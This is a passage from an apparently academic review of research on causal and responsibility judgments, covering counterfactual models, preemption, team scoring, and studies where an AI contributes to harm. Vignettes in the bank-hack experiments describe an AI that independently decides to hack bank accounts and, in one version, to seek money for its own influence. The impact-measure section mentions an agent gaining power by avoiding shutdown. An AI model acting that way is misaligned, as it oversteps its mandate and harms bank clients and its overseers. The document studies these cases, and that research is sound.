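In each of two experiments, 200 people were split into four groups of 50 and saw 24 scenes. One group judged what would have happened without blue, another judged what blue intended, and a third judged how responsible blue was. The fourth group rated blue's effort in the first experiment and explained the outcomes in writing in the second.

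| Predictors of blue's responsibility | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Intention | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Counterfactual and intention | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Counterfactual and effort | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Visible features | 0.48 | 0.45 |

In one scene, blue pushes a box into red's way although another box already blocks the star. Red would have failed regardless, but participants still held blue very responsible because blue clearly meant to hinder red. In two other scenes, blue's apparent intention and effort were about the same, but participants held blue more responsible for red's success when red could not have reached the star alone than when red could have gone through a gap in the wall.

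In the second experiment, red sometimes anticipated what blue would do. In one scene, blue goes to a box as if to pull it aside, red heads that way, and blue then leaves the box where it is. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue changed nothing physically, but many participants wrote that blue had tricked red. A measure based only on what an agent moved would miss this contribution.

Wu and colleagues calculated the correlations in the table using other participants' average judgments as predictors instead of the simulated values. The results show that responsibility judgments depend on what people believe about alternatives and intentions, but they are weaker evidence that the planning model produces those beliefs. The model's simulations correlated with participants' counterfactual judgments at 0.95 in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. The correlation for its inferred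 intentions fell from 0.97 to 0.72.

Wu and colleagues also predicted red's responsibility by assuming that it falls as blue's rises, and these predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.80. This seems to conflict with the team games, where people did not divide a fixed amount of blame. People may trade off responsibility more between two agents with opposed or dependent roles than between teammates, but the experiment did not test that idea against an alternative.

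### When scenes become hard to simulate

The collision experiments used two or three balls. *Causal judgments in complex situations* (Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg, 2026) extended them to scenes with up to 12. Separate groups of 50 people watched the same 20 videos, and each group judged either whether B would have gone through the gate without A, whether A influenced how B went through, or whether A caused B to go through.

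Together, the "whether" and "how" judgments predicted the causal ratings very well (0.94), but "how" alone did almost as well (0.935), compared with 0.81 for "whether" alone. When each participant was analyzed separately, "how" alone gave the best fit for 29 of the 50, "whether" alone for 12 and the combination for 9.

People's "whether" judgments also matched the model's simulations less closely as the number of balls rose, while their "how" judgments still matched well. In the most crowded scenes, the two kinds of human judgment were almost perfectly correlated, although the simulated values were not. People may therefore have stopped simulating and answered the "whether" question by following the chain of contacts from A to B. Lu and colleagues also report that participants' written explanations contained less counterfactual thinking in complex scenes.

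This is the most serious challenge to the model so far, because it suggests that people base causal judgments on counterfactual simulation mainly when simulation is easy. Each level of complexity had only four videos, so it is uncertain at what level people switch away from simulation. The identical-collision experiment still shows that people consider alternatives in simple scenes.

A related problem is that the model doesn't determine its weights in advance. Researchers fit them after collecting the ratings. In the 2021 experiment with three balls, the version of the model with only "whether" and "how" gave them similar weights, 30 and 35. In the 2026 experiments, "how" had nearly four times the weight of "whether", and it had the larger weight even among the simpler scenes. People also differ. Some of the 2021 participants relied mostly on "how", and others on "whether" and "sufficient".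 The model can describe such differences, but it can't yet predict who will show them or when.

The model has no term for normality, and it predicts too low a causal rating for a ball that reaches the target just before another would have. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also fails if removing a cause would leave even the details of the outcome unchanged. The disjunctive version of the motion detector story seems to be such a case, because the detector goes off in the same way without Suzy. Her D is then 0, so the model does not count her as a cause at all, whereas participants rated her above the middle of the scale. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that the model could remove several causes at once, which would bring it closer to the loosened but-for test.

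Outside physics, it is often unclear what to simulate. For the blue agent, we could imagine its absence, a different intention or another agent in its place, and the answer might depend on which we choose. Sometimes nobody has a good enough model of the situation to run the simulation. Gerstenberg and colleagues give the example of whether the fall of Lehman Brothers caused the financial crisis, which we can't use their account to answer without an accurate causal model of the financial system.

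## Preempted and late contributions

When one ball reaches its target just before another would have, the first preempts the second, as Suzy's rock preempts Billy's by shattering the bottle first. If the two rocks arrive together, the outcome is overdetermined. The but-for test treats these cases alike, but people distinguish them. They say that only Suzy broke the bottle when her rock arrives first. When two balls struck a third together in an experiment, participants gave high responsibility ratings to both balls that struck it.

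The formulas for causal strength can give badly wrong answers in these cases. In a model that includes only the two throws and the bottle, the necessity-sufficiency measure gives each throw a strength equal to its normality. If Billy throws rocks all the time (0.9) and Suzy hardly ever does (0.1), Billy's throw gets a strength of 0.9 even though his rock never touched the bottle.

### What separates the two cases

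One approach is to trace the process that produced the outcome. In *Causation*, Rose and Danks contrast "transference" views of causation with "dependence" views. On a transference view, a cause passes something, such as energy, to its effect. Suzy's rock passes energy to the bottle, while Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. If the rocks arrive together, both pass energy to the bottle. The "how" test of the simulation model gives the same answers, since moving Billy's late throw slightly would not change how the bottle broke. This approach handles double prevention poorly. The barista who secretly served decaf passed nothing to James's tiredness, yet participants rated such events highly.

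A second approach uses a causal model and holds intermediate facts fixed. Halpern, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), explains the judgment by the fact that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. The model therefore needs variables for the hits as well as the throws:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = min(Billy throws, 1 − Suzy hits)

bottle breaks = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

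The actual value of "Billy hits" is 0, and if we hold it there, the outcome depends on Suzy's throw. For the simultaneous case, we change only the second equation, to "Billy hits = Billy throws". The actual value of "Billy hits" is now 1, so the two throws are a cause only together, like the shots at the siege.

Whether a contribution counts as preempted depends entirely on one equation, so a modeler could excuse a contributor just by writing that equation differently. One of the marksmen at the siege, for example, might claim that another bullet had preempted his. To prevent this, Dyrkolbotn proposes that a possible cause count as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. In Billy's case, film of the rocks would be enough.

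The third approach describes the outcome in more detail. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) uses the example of two assassins, one of whom shoots a few moments before the other. The first causes an early death, which the paper treats as a different event from a later one, just as an immediate death differs from one in a hundred years. Similarly, the bottle would have broken slightly later without Suzy's throw but exactly as it did without Billy's, so only Suzy's counts as a cause. When the rocks arrive together, removing either would change how the glass shatters, so both throws count.

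People do seem to think this way at least some of the time. *A question of detail* (2021) reports that in preemption cases, people's choices of the actual cause matched counterfactuals about the specific event as it happened. The two did not match only when the counterfactual was about the outcome in general. In the three experiments of *Causing Time*, participants judged actions that could only advance or postpone an inevitable outcome. Their ratings rose the more an action changed the timing, in much the same way whether it advanced or postponed the outcome.

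That similarity is a problem for the third approach. A doctor who keeps a dying patient alive for another week changes when the patient dies, but it would be odd to call the doctor a cause of the death. The approach also needs some limit on how much detail counts, since almost anything nearby changes some tiny detail of an outcome.

### Arriving first is not acting first

Someone who didn't see the rocks land has to work out which one arrived first. Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020) model this judgment based on each cause's strength, when it began and how long it takes to work. Suppose Billy throws one second before Suzy, but his rock takes three seconds to reach the bottle and hers takes one. Her rock arrives a second before his would, so Suzy preempts Billy even though she threw later. In four experiments, participants combined this information as the model predicted.

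A later event can also preempt an earlier one. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) cites a 2003 study by Mandel in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash before the poison takes effect. People chose the crash as the cause of death, even though the poison had already made death practically certain. This counts against a model by Spellman, in which an event is more of a cause the more it changes the probability of the outcome when it occurs.

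### Playing on after the result is settled

Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested Spellman's idea in teams whose members act in turn. In their first experiment, 41 people judged 32 teams in an invented Olympic sport. Each team had three athletes, who each scored from 0 to 10 points and knew the scores of the teammates before them. A team needed at least 15 points to qualify. Participants saw the scores one at a time, estimating the team's chances after each, and then rated every athlete's credit or blame from 0 to 10 on separate sliders.

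The most useful teams are those in which all three athletes had the same score. If each scores 8, the team has 16 points, enough to win, before the third athlete starts. If each scores 2, the team has already lost by then, because even a perfect 10 from the third athlete would bring the total only to 14. The formula 1/(N + 1) gives each athlete 1/2 in both teams, because one other score would have to change before that athlete's score mattered. But participants gave the third athlete an average of 2.79 points less credit than the first two when the win was already certain, and only 0.71 points less when it was still open. For losses, they gave the third athlete 1.97 points less blame than the first two when the loss was already certain, and about the same blame, 0.11 points more, when it was not.

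Spellman's model predicts the direction of this effect. It also implies that the third athlete's score shouldn't affect credit or blame once the result is certain, but participants still gave more credit and less blame for a high score than for a low one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado's explanation is that people also consider whether the performance would have made a difference if the teammates had done somewhat better or worse.

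The second experiment differed only in that the athletes did not know each other's scores. They competed at the same time in one version, with 56 participants, and in turn in the other, with 22. Participants still saw the scores one by one. In teams with identical scores, the reduction in the third athlete's credit disappeared, as the average differences were all below 0.3 points and none was significant. In teams with unequal scores, certainty lowered the third athlete's credit by 0.40 points, compared with 2.95 in the first experiment. The researchers attribute the remaining reduction to comparisons with the teammates, since the same score looks worse beside two high ones.

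So the reduction seems to depend on what the athlete knew. Someone who knows that the team has already lost has a reason not to try hard, so a low score is weak evidence about their ability. Preemption works differently, because Billy doesn't become a cause of the bottle breaking just because he didn't know that Suzy had thrown. Participants apparently treated a late score as contributing to the team's total, even when the total had already passed 15. But the comparison between competing at once and competing in turn is weak, because one of the groups had only 22 people. The question was also about responsibility rather than causation.

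### The first basket and the last

In five other experiments, with 5,507 participants in total, Henne and colleagues (2021) asked about causes and found that order has opposite effects depending on whether the outcome requires all the events or only one. When a team needed all its baskets to win a basketball game, people were more inclined to say that the last basket caused the win than to say the first did. When either event was enough, they favored the earlier one. Woodward describes a scenario of the second kind, in which someone wins a bet if either of two players makes a three-point shot. One player makes it at the start of the game and the other near the end, and people say that the first shot won the bet.

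Henne and colleagues explain both effects by proposing that people more readily imagine recent events going differently than earlier ones, so a recent event would affect judgments as an abnormal one does. Suppose people imagine the earlier basket happening with probability 0.9 and the later one with probability 0.6. The necessity-sufficiency measure is then 0.94 for the later basket and 0.64 for the earlier one if the team needs both, and 0.6 and 0.9 if either is enough. Two results fit this explanation: asking participants to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened the effect of structure, and asking them to imagine the later event going differently strengthened it.

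*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, applies the same idea to a story by Thanawala and Erb. Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would stop it, Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. Participants rated Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, but rated Anna higher when Clara acted second, including in the order Anna, Clara, Brad. In that order, Brad's action is the most recent, so people easily imagine him leaving the scanner off, which would make Clara's action unnecessary. A simple preference for later events would instead favor Clara, who acted after Anna.

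The researchers fitted the effect size model with a separate value of s, the probability of copying what actually happened, for each position in the order. The best values were 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. This version correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a simpler version that added a bonus for later events. Because there were only eight averages, the simpler version's lower correlation is less convincing evidence against it than its incorrect ranking.

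In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, when two people did the same thing one after the other, participants tended to pick the later person as the cause. This tendency almost vanished when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one had not.

Woodward objects that the bet is a different kind of case. Once the first player has scored, the second shot is irrelevant to winning, so people who name the first shot aren't choosing between two causes. Woodward adds that any difference-making account implies this. That seems hasty, because without the first shot the second would have won the bet. If the bet pays out as soon as someone scores, the second shot is like Billy's rock. If the bet is settled only when someone checks the score sheet after the game, the case is closer to overdetermination, and a preference for the first shot does need a psychological explanation.

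### Being a cause at all

Woodward argues more broadly that preemption judgments are not causal selection. When a fire needs both dry leaves and a match, people accept both as relevant and then favor one. In the bottle case, they don't regard Billy's throw as relevant at all. Woodward therefore expects the judgment to stay the same regardless of whether Suzy or Billy is the one who throws rocks every day while the other almost never does.

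The evidence for this comes from Patricia Cheng and colleagues' experiment with simulated collisions, which Woodward's 2026 preprint cites as forthcoming. Ratings were at the top of the scale for the preempting cause and at zero for the preempted one, regardless of base rates. In ordinary selection, by contrast, the favored cause usually gets a higher rating than the other, but neither rating is at an extreme. Collisions are unlikely to be the reason base rates had no effect, because Gerstenberg and Icard found that expectations did change which joint cause people chose in collisions.

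Ratings at the ends of a scale can hide an effect, since a rating of zero can't fall any further, but these ratings could still have moved inward. If preemption worked like an ordinary disjunctive structure, abnormal deflation should have lowered the rating of a rare preempting event, and the rating of a common preempted event should have risen, but neither change occurred. The result is provisional because Woodward gives no sample size or average ratings. Woodward also says that forbidding Billy to throw while allowing Suzy to makes no difference, which is plausible, but cites no experiment on that.

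If the result holds, people decide whether something was a cause before they consider how much of a cause it was. Normality and graded pivotality belong to the second step. They help explain why the professor seems more of a cause than the assistant, or why one vote of eleven gets less credit than one of six, but every contribution in those cases had already counted as a cause. A formula that skips the first step will give Billy half the responsibility for the broken bottle, or more than half if he throws often enough.

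The first step also seems fairly resistant to other changes in the story. *Irreversible onehit and reversible sustaining causation*, by Ross and Woodward, argues that preemption looks different when the outcome is reversible. A bottle stays broken once it has been hit, whereas a lamp needs continuous power to stay lit. If a second power source comes on after the first, it can help keep the lamp lit, so the two sources might seem more alike as causes. Henne, Perez and McCracken (2024) tested this in three experiments and found no evidence that reversibility affects causal judgments in cases of late preemption.

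Some theories nevertheless give normality a role in the first step. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), compare two cases with the same pattern of dependence. In one, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin hadn't. In the other, someone adds an antidote to a drink, and a second person then adds poison, which the antidote neutralizes. The second person would not have added the poison without the antidote. So the drinker would still have died without the assassin in the first case, and would still have survived without the antidote in the second. People call the assassin a cause of the death, but they don't call the antidote a cause of the survival.

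If we hold the second person's behavior fixed, both outcomes depend on the first person, so this method counts the first person's action as a cause in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock add a requirement that the imagined alternative be at least as normal as what happened. A drink that nobody poisons meets this requirement, but a poisoned drink without the antidote doesn't, because the second person poisons only drinks that already contain the antidote. Normality here determines which alternatives are worth considering. Cheng and colleagues' experiment varied how often the causes occurred, so it doesn't test this role of normality.

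Philosophers also disagree about how much weight preemption judgments deserve. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) argues that intuition contradicts the simple counterfactual theory in only some preemption cases, and that the theory is defensible if we compare the cause and the outcome with specific alternatives. In *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, Clarke argues that no coherent theory can match typical intuitions about both preemption cases, such as Suzy and Billy, and cases like the antidote.

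## Judgments when one contributor is an AI system

The contributors in most of these experiments were people or inanimate objects. An AI system doesn't fit easily into either group. It can choose how to carry out a task, but people may still see it as a tool that someone else is using.

### A bank hack with two contributors

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave fifty participants a story in which a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. They rated the AI as much more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45.0) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

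The user's request led to the AI's action, and the hack as described needed both, so this is a causal chain and not a case of overdetermination. The experiment therefore can't show whether people hold an AI less responsible when a second contributor would have been enough to cause the outcome on its own.

Participants thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16.1 out of 100) than without the user (38.3), which may partly explain the causal ratings. The AI also acted last, broke the law and meant to do so, while the user's request was harmless. In their written explanations, participants mentioned intention or foreseeability most often (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

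The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The table shows the average causal ratings.

| Who decided what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 |

When the user specified the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI still acted last. They thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22), so the but-for test can't explain the 20-point gap in causal ratings. Norm violations don't obviously explain it either, since both contributors broke a norm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to do anything else. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues,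 where one human told another to do harm, participants generally rated the person who carried out the instruction as more of a cause.

Giving the AI still more autonomy made no detectable difference. In the third version, the user only mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, yet the ratings were almost the same as when the user had asked for money. Participants seem to have cared more about who chose the crime than about how independent the AI was in other ways. Oddly, they still gave the user a rating of 48, though he had done little more than describe his plans.

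### The same part played by a human and an AI

The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. The AI told the human to make money, with or without telling him to hack the bank, and the human hacked it. The table combines these causal ratings with those from the second experiment, so each row compares a human and an AI in the same role.

| Instruction | Part played | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
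| "Hack the bank" | Gave the instruction | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| | Carried it out | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| "Make money" | Gave the instruction | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| | Carried it out | 92.7 | 79.5 |

In every row, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI in the same role, by 13 to 26 points. When the instruction was only to make money, participants gave a higher rating to whoever did the hacking, human or AI, than to whoever gave the instruction. When the instruction specified the hacking, they gave the higher rating to the human in either role.

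The formulas for causal strength have no term for whether a contributor is a human or an AI. They might still explain the result if people find it easier to imagine a human refusing an instruction than an AI doing so. Carro and Lagnado asked participants only how likely the losses would have been without each contributor, and the answers did not differ significantly between a human and an AI in the same role.

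The size of the gap is uncertain because each row compares participants from two separate experiments, whose average ages were about 38 and 45. The swapped story is also stranger than the original, since the AI wants money to launch its own political campaign, and some participants may not have taken that seriously.

### Adding a developer, or dividing the AI

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version with an explicit instruction to hack, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and the user went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

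| Instruction | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| "Make money" | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, even though it was far from the hack. The user's rating for the vague request was lower than in the second experiment (38.1 against 50.9). Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer reduced the user's rating but not the AI's. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the AI's rating also fell, from 79.5 to 73.3, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

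The user's lower rating looks like supersession, since the developer broke a norm and the user's request did not. Supersession is weaker when the rated event is itself abnormal, which could explain why the malicious user's rating did not fall. But no version of the experiment had a careful developer, so its results can't separate the effect of the developer's negligence from that of adding a third contributor.

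The last experiment gives some reason to suspect the latter. It added no new wrongdoer but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the request was vague, the user's causal rating was 25.0, about half the rating with an undivided AI. The language model was rated 68.7 and the tool 78.4. When the instruction was explicit, dividing the AI made little difference, and the user's rating was 88.7.

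Participants used separate scales, so they could rate the machine higher without rating the user lower. They may still have divided causation among more contributors, unlike participants in the team games. If so, describing the machine in more detail can make the user seem less of a cause, much as the choice of variables can change the result of a formal definition.

### Shared driving

In the bank stories, the human and the AI contributed different kinds of action. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024), both contribute by driving, taking turns on a commute by car through a small grid of streets. The human knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where traffic is congested. Neither knows about accidents in advance. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the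 way, and the human decides.

The model of the human's responsibility for arriving late depends on that decision:

responsibility = a + b₁ × expectancy + b₂ × success + b₃ × expectancy × success

Expectancy is the probability that the human would have made the other decision, given what they knew. It is high when the actual decision was surprising. Success is the probability that the car would have arrived on time after the other decision, which the model estimates by simulating the rest of the drive. The model bases the AI's responsibility on whether the human would have arrived on time without the AI's help, and assigns the AI more responsibility when the human has less.

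Fifty participants judged 16 failed commutes, arranged in eight pairs. The car took the same route in both commutes of a pair, but traffic elsewhere differed, so the other decision would have worked in only one of them. Participants held the human 6.5 points more responsible in that commute (95% interval −0.8 to 13.8). This is only weak evidence that the alternative affected their judgments.

Across all the commutes, the counterfactual model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a model that counted only how long the human drove. For ratings of the AI, driving time alone was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the counterfactual model.

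Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to mean that people also consider each driver's actual contribution. Individual answers support this interpretation, because driving time best predicted how 21 of the 50 participants rated the human, and every other model was the best predictor for fewer participants. It is less clear that people judge humans by alternatives and AI systems by what they did, because only the human could decide who drove, and ratings of the AI varied little between commutes. An experiment in which the AI decides who drives would help separate the effect of being an AI from the effect of having less control.

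### Why responsibility shifts in different directions

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that an AI assistant reduces the responsibility people assign to a driver. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with the right of way. The AI assistant is either off or advises the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

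When there was a crash, the driver's average rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's was 137 points higher. Participants mostly described the assistant as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

Participants held an active assistant much more responsible when a crash was avoided than when one happened. A simple counterfactual explanation may be that a warning is more likely to prevent a crash than to cause one. After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the active assistant's.

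A follow-up with 194 participants replaced the AI with a non-AI system and looked only at crashes. Participants did not rate this system as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues also report no significant change for the driver, but the driver's average rating was 17 points lower when the system was active, with an interval from 6 to 29 points. A non-AI warning may therefore slightly reduce the driver's perceived responsibility too. The clearer difference between the two systems is that only the AI was rated more responsible when active.

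*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite shift. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants considered a two-member bank team that processed loan applications and, according to an internal investigation, made a harmful mistake. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100.

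| Whose responsibility participants judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, for discrimination (experiment 1) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Their own, for irresponsible lending (experiment 3) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Their own, for discrimination (experiment 4) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Another employee's, for discrimination (experiment 4) | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In the second experiment, participants judged another employee, and the effect was similar whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only put wrong file numbers on applications. An AI partner increased the human's share even when participants were judging themselves.

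These results seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had active help with one who did not. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, in teams that always had two members. An AI partner may take some responsibility away from a person, but less than a human partner would. That would also fit the role-swapped bank story, in which an AI got a lower rating than a human for the same part.

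When participants divide responsibility between a human and an AI on a single slider, every point they withhold from the AI goes to the human. On separate scales, they could rate both high or both low. The lending results are therefore weak evidence that people would hold the human more responsible in absolute terms.

The studies also differed in whether participants were told who did what. In the bank hack, they were told that the AI had chosen the crime, but the lending story did not identify who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their assumptions about humans and AI systems. In the second lending experiment, participants judged the human more autonomous relative to an AI than to another human, and this accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility. They rated autonomy after responsibility, though, so some may have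 chosen autonomy ratings that justified their earlier answers. In the fourth experiment, how capable the AI's mind seemed did not explain the effect.

The studies suggest that people assign more responsibility to the machine when they believe it chose the harmful action, and more to the person when they see the machine as carrying out someone else's choice. This doesn't explain why participants also assigned some responsibility to an assistant that only gave warnings.

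A literature search found no experiment that varied whether the structure was conjunctive or disjunctive while holding an AI contributor's action fixed. The driving pairs come closest, because they vary whether a different human decision would have changed the result. We therefore don't know whether people would rate an AI as less of a cause when another contribution was also sufficient, or whether abnormal deflation applies to an AI that breaks a rule.

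### Language models as judges of responsibility

Companies may also use language models to evaluate people who work together. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this the way people do. In their task, two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's strength is the greatest force they can produce, and their effort is the share of that strength they use, so their force is strength times effort. The pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

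Suppose Ann has a strength of 8 and uses half of it, while Ben has a strength of 4 and uses all of it. Each produces a force of 4, so together they can't lift a box that weighs 9. If blame depends on the force each person produces, they are equally to blame. But Ann could have made the lift succeed by trying harder, while Ben was already using all his strength.

The rule that best matches people combines actual effort with what each contestant could have done. For a failure, it is

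blame = ½ × (1 − own effort) + ¼ × (P(own) + 1 − P(partner))

where P(own) is the share of the contestant's higher effort levels that would have lifted the box, and P(partner) is the same for the other contestant. P(own) is 0.76 for Ann and 0 for Ben, so Ann's blame is 0.69 and Ben's is 0.06. Across the 55 scenarios, this rule correlated with people's average judgments at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes.

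The researchers gave text versions of the scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4 (the January 2024 version), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and GPT-4o (November 2024). When two contestants produced the same force, all three models gave them similar blame or credit, while people blamed the stronger one more for a failure and gave the weaker one more credit for a success. When two contestants made the same effort, people treated them alike, but the models gave the stronger one more credit and less blame.

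In a second experiment, people and models judged how large a bonus each contestant should get. The bonuses people chose closely followed effort, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes. The bonuses the models chose again followed force most closely.

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extended the questions about blame and credit to ten models by adding GPT-3.5, four Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with the force rule and with the combined rule that best matches people's answers. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

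| Model | Force, failures | Combined, failures | Force, successes | Combined, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
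| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Judgments about successes hardly distinguish the two rules, because most models fit both well. For failures, the force rule describes seven of the ten models better, and the largest Qwen model fits both rules about equally. The judgments of GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model correlate negatively with the force rule's predictions, so these models tended to blame contestants more for producing more force. They may have given a higher number to whoever contributed more, whether the question was about blame or credit.

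Larger models generally came closer to people's judgments of failure. In the first paper, the correlation with those judgments was −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out how a failure could have become a success than how a success could have become a failure. They did not ask the models such counterfactual questions directly, so the models might be able to answer them but not use the answers when assigning blame.

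All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer immediately with a number, without reasoning first. Newer tests suggest that reasoning can bring models' answers closer to people's. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with people among the models that had agreed least, up to a correlation of about 0.85. But those questions were about probabilities in causal systems, not responsibility.

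*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested responsibility with a health care story and a five-point scale. On average, reasoning models rated responsibility for a disease at 3.91, people at 3.94, and models without reasoning at 3.66. Similar averages don't establish that the reasoning models follow the same rule as people. In the lifting task, GPT-4's judgments of credit correlated with people's at 0.90, even though GPT-4 gave more credit to the stronger of two contestants who worked equally hard and people did not.

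## What AI impact measures charge for jointly caused outcomes

People and language models assign responsibility after the event. The designer of an AI agent can instead set a penalty for the agent's effects in advance by adding an impact measure to its objective. The measure's formula also determines how large the penalty is when someone else helped produce the outcome.

Designers usually define a reward for the task and for little else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent whose reward depends on getting from A to B quickly, with a vase standing in the shortest path. Nothing in that reward counts against breaking the vase, and nobody could list everything an agent should leave intact. An impact measure is a general substitute for such a list. To compute one, the designer chooses a baseline, which is a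 state of the world to compare with the actual one, and a way to measure the deviation between the two. The agent then receives

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

where β sets how much the deviation matters. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

### Two measures and their baselines

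Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, they compare how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from the actual state, and they average the losses:

deviation = average over states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability from actual state, 0)

Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more.

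Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(x) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect for goal i if it now did x. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

The goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most of the side effects tested, presumably because an action that makes one goal unachievable tends to do the same to others. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue its goals, since avoiding shutdown would increase that ability. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, places the two measures in the same family.

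The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it had no part in. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent it. A baseline in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt did so, then put the vase back to break, as it would have without the agent. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the result of each action with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step.

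More recent work mostly keeps this comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects still typically penalize deviations from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact the fourth of five ranked objectives and compares expected values because the agent may be unsure what state the world is in.

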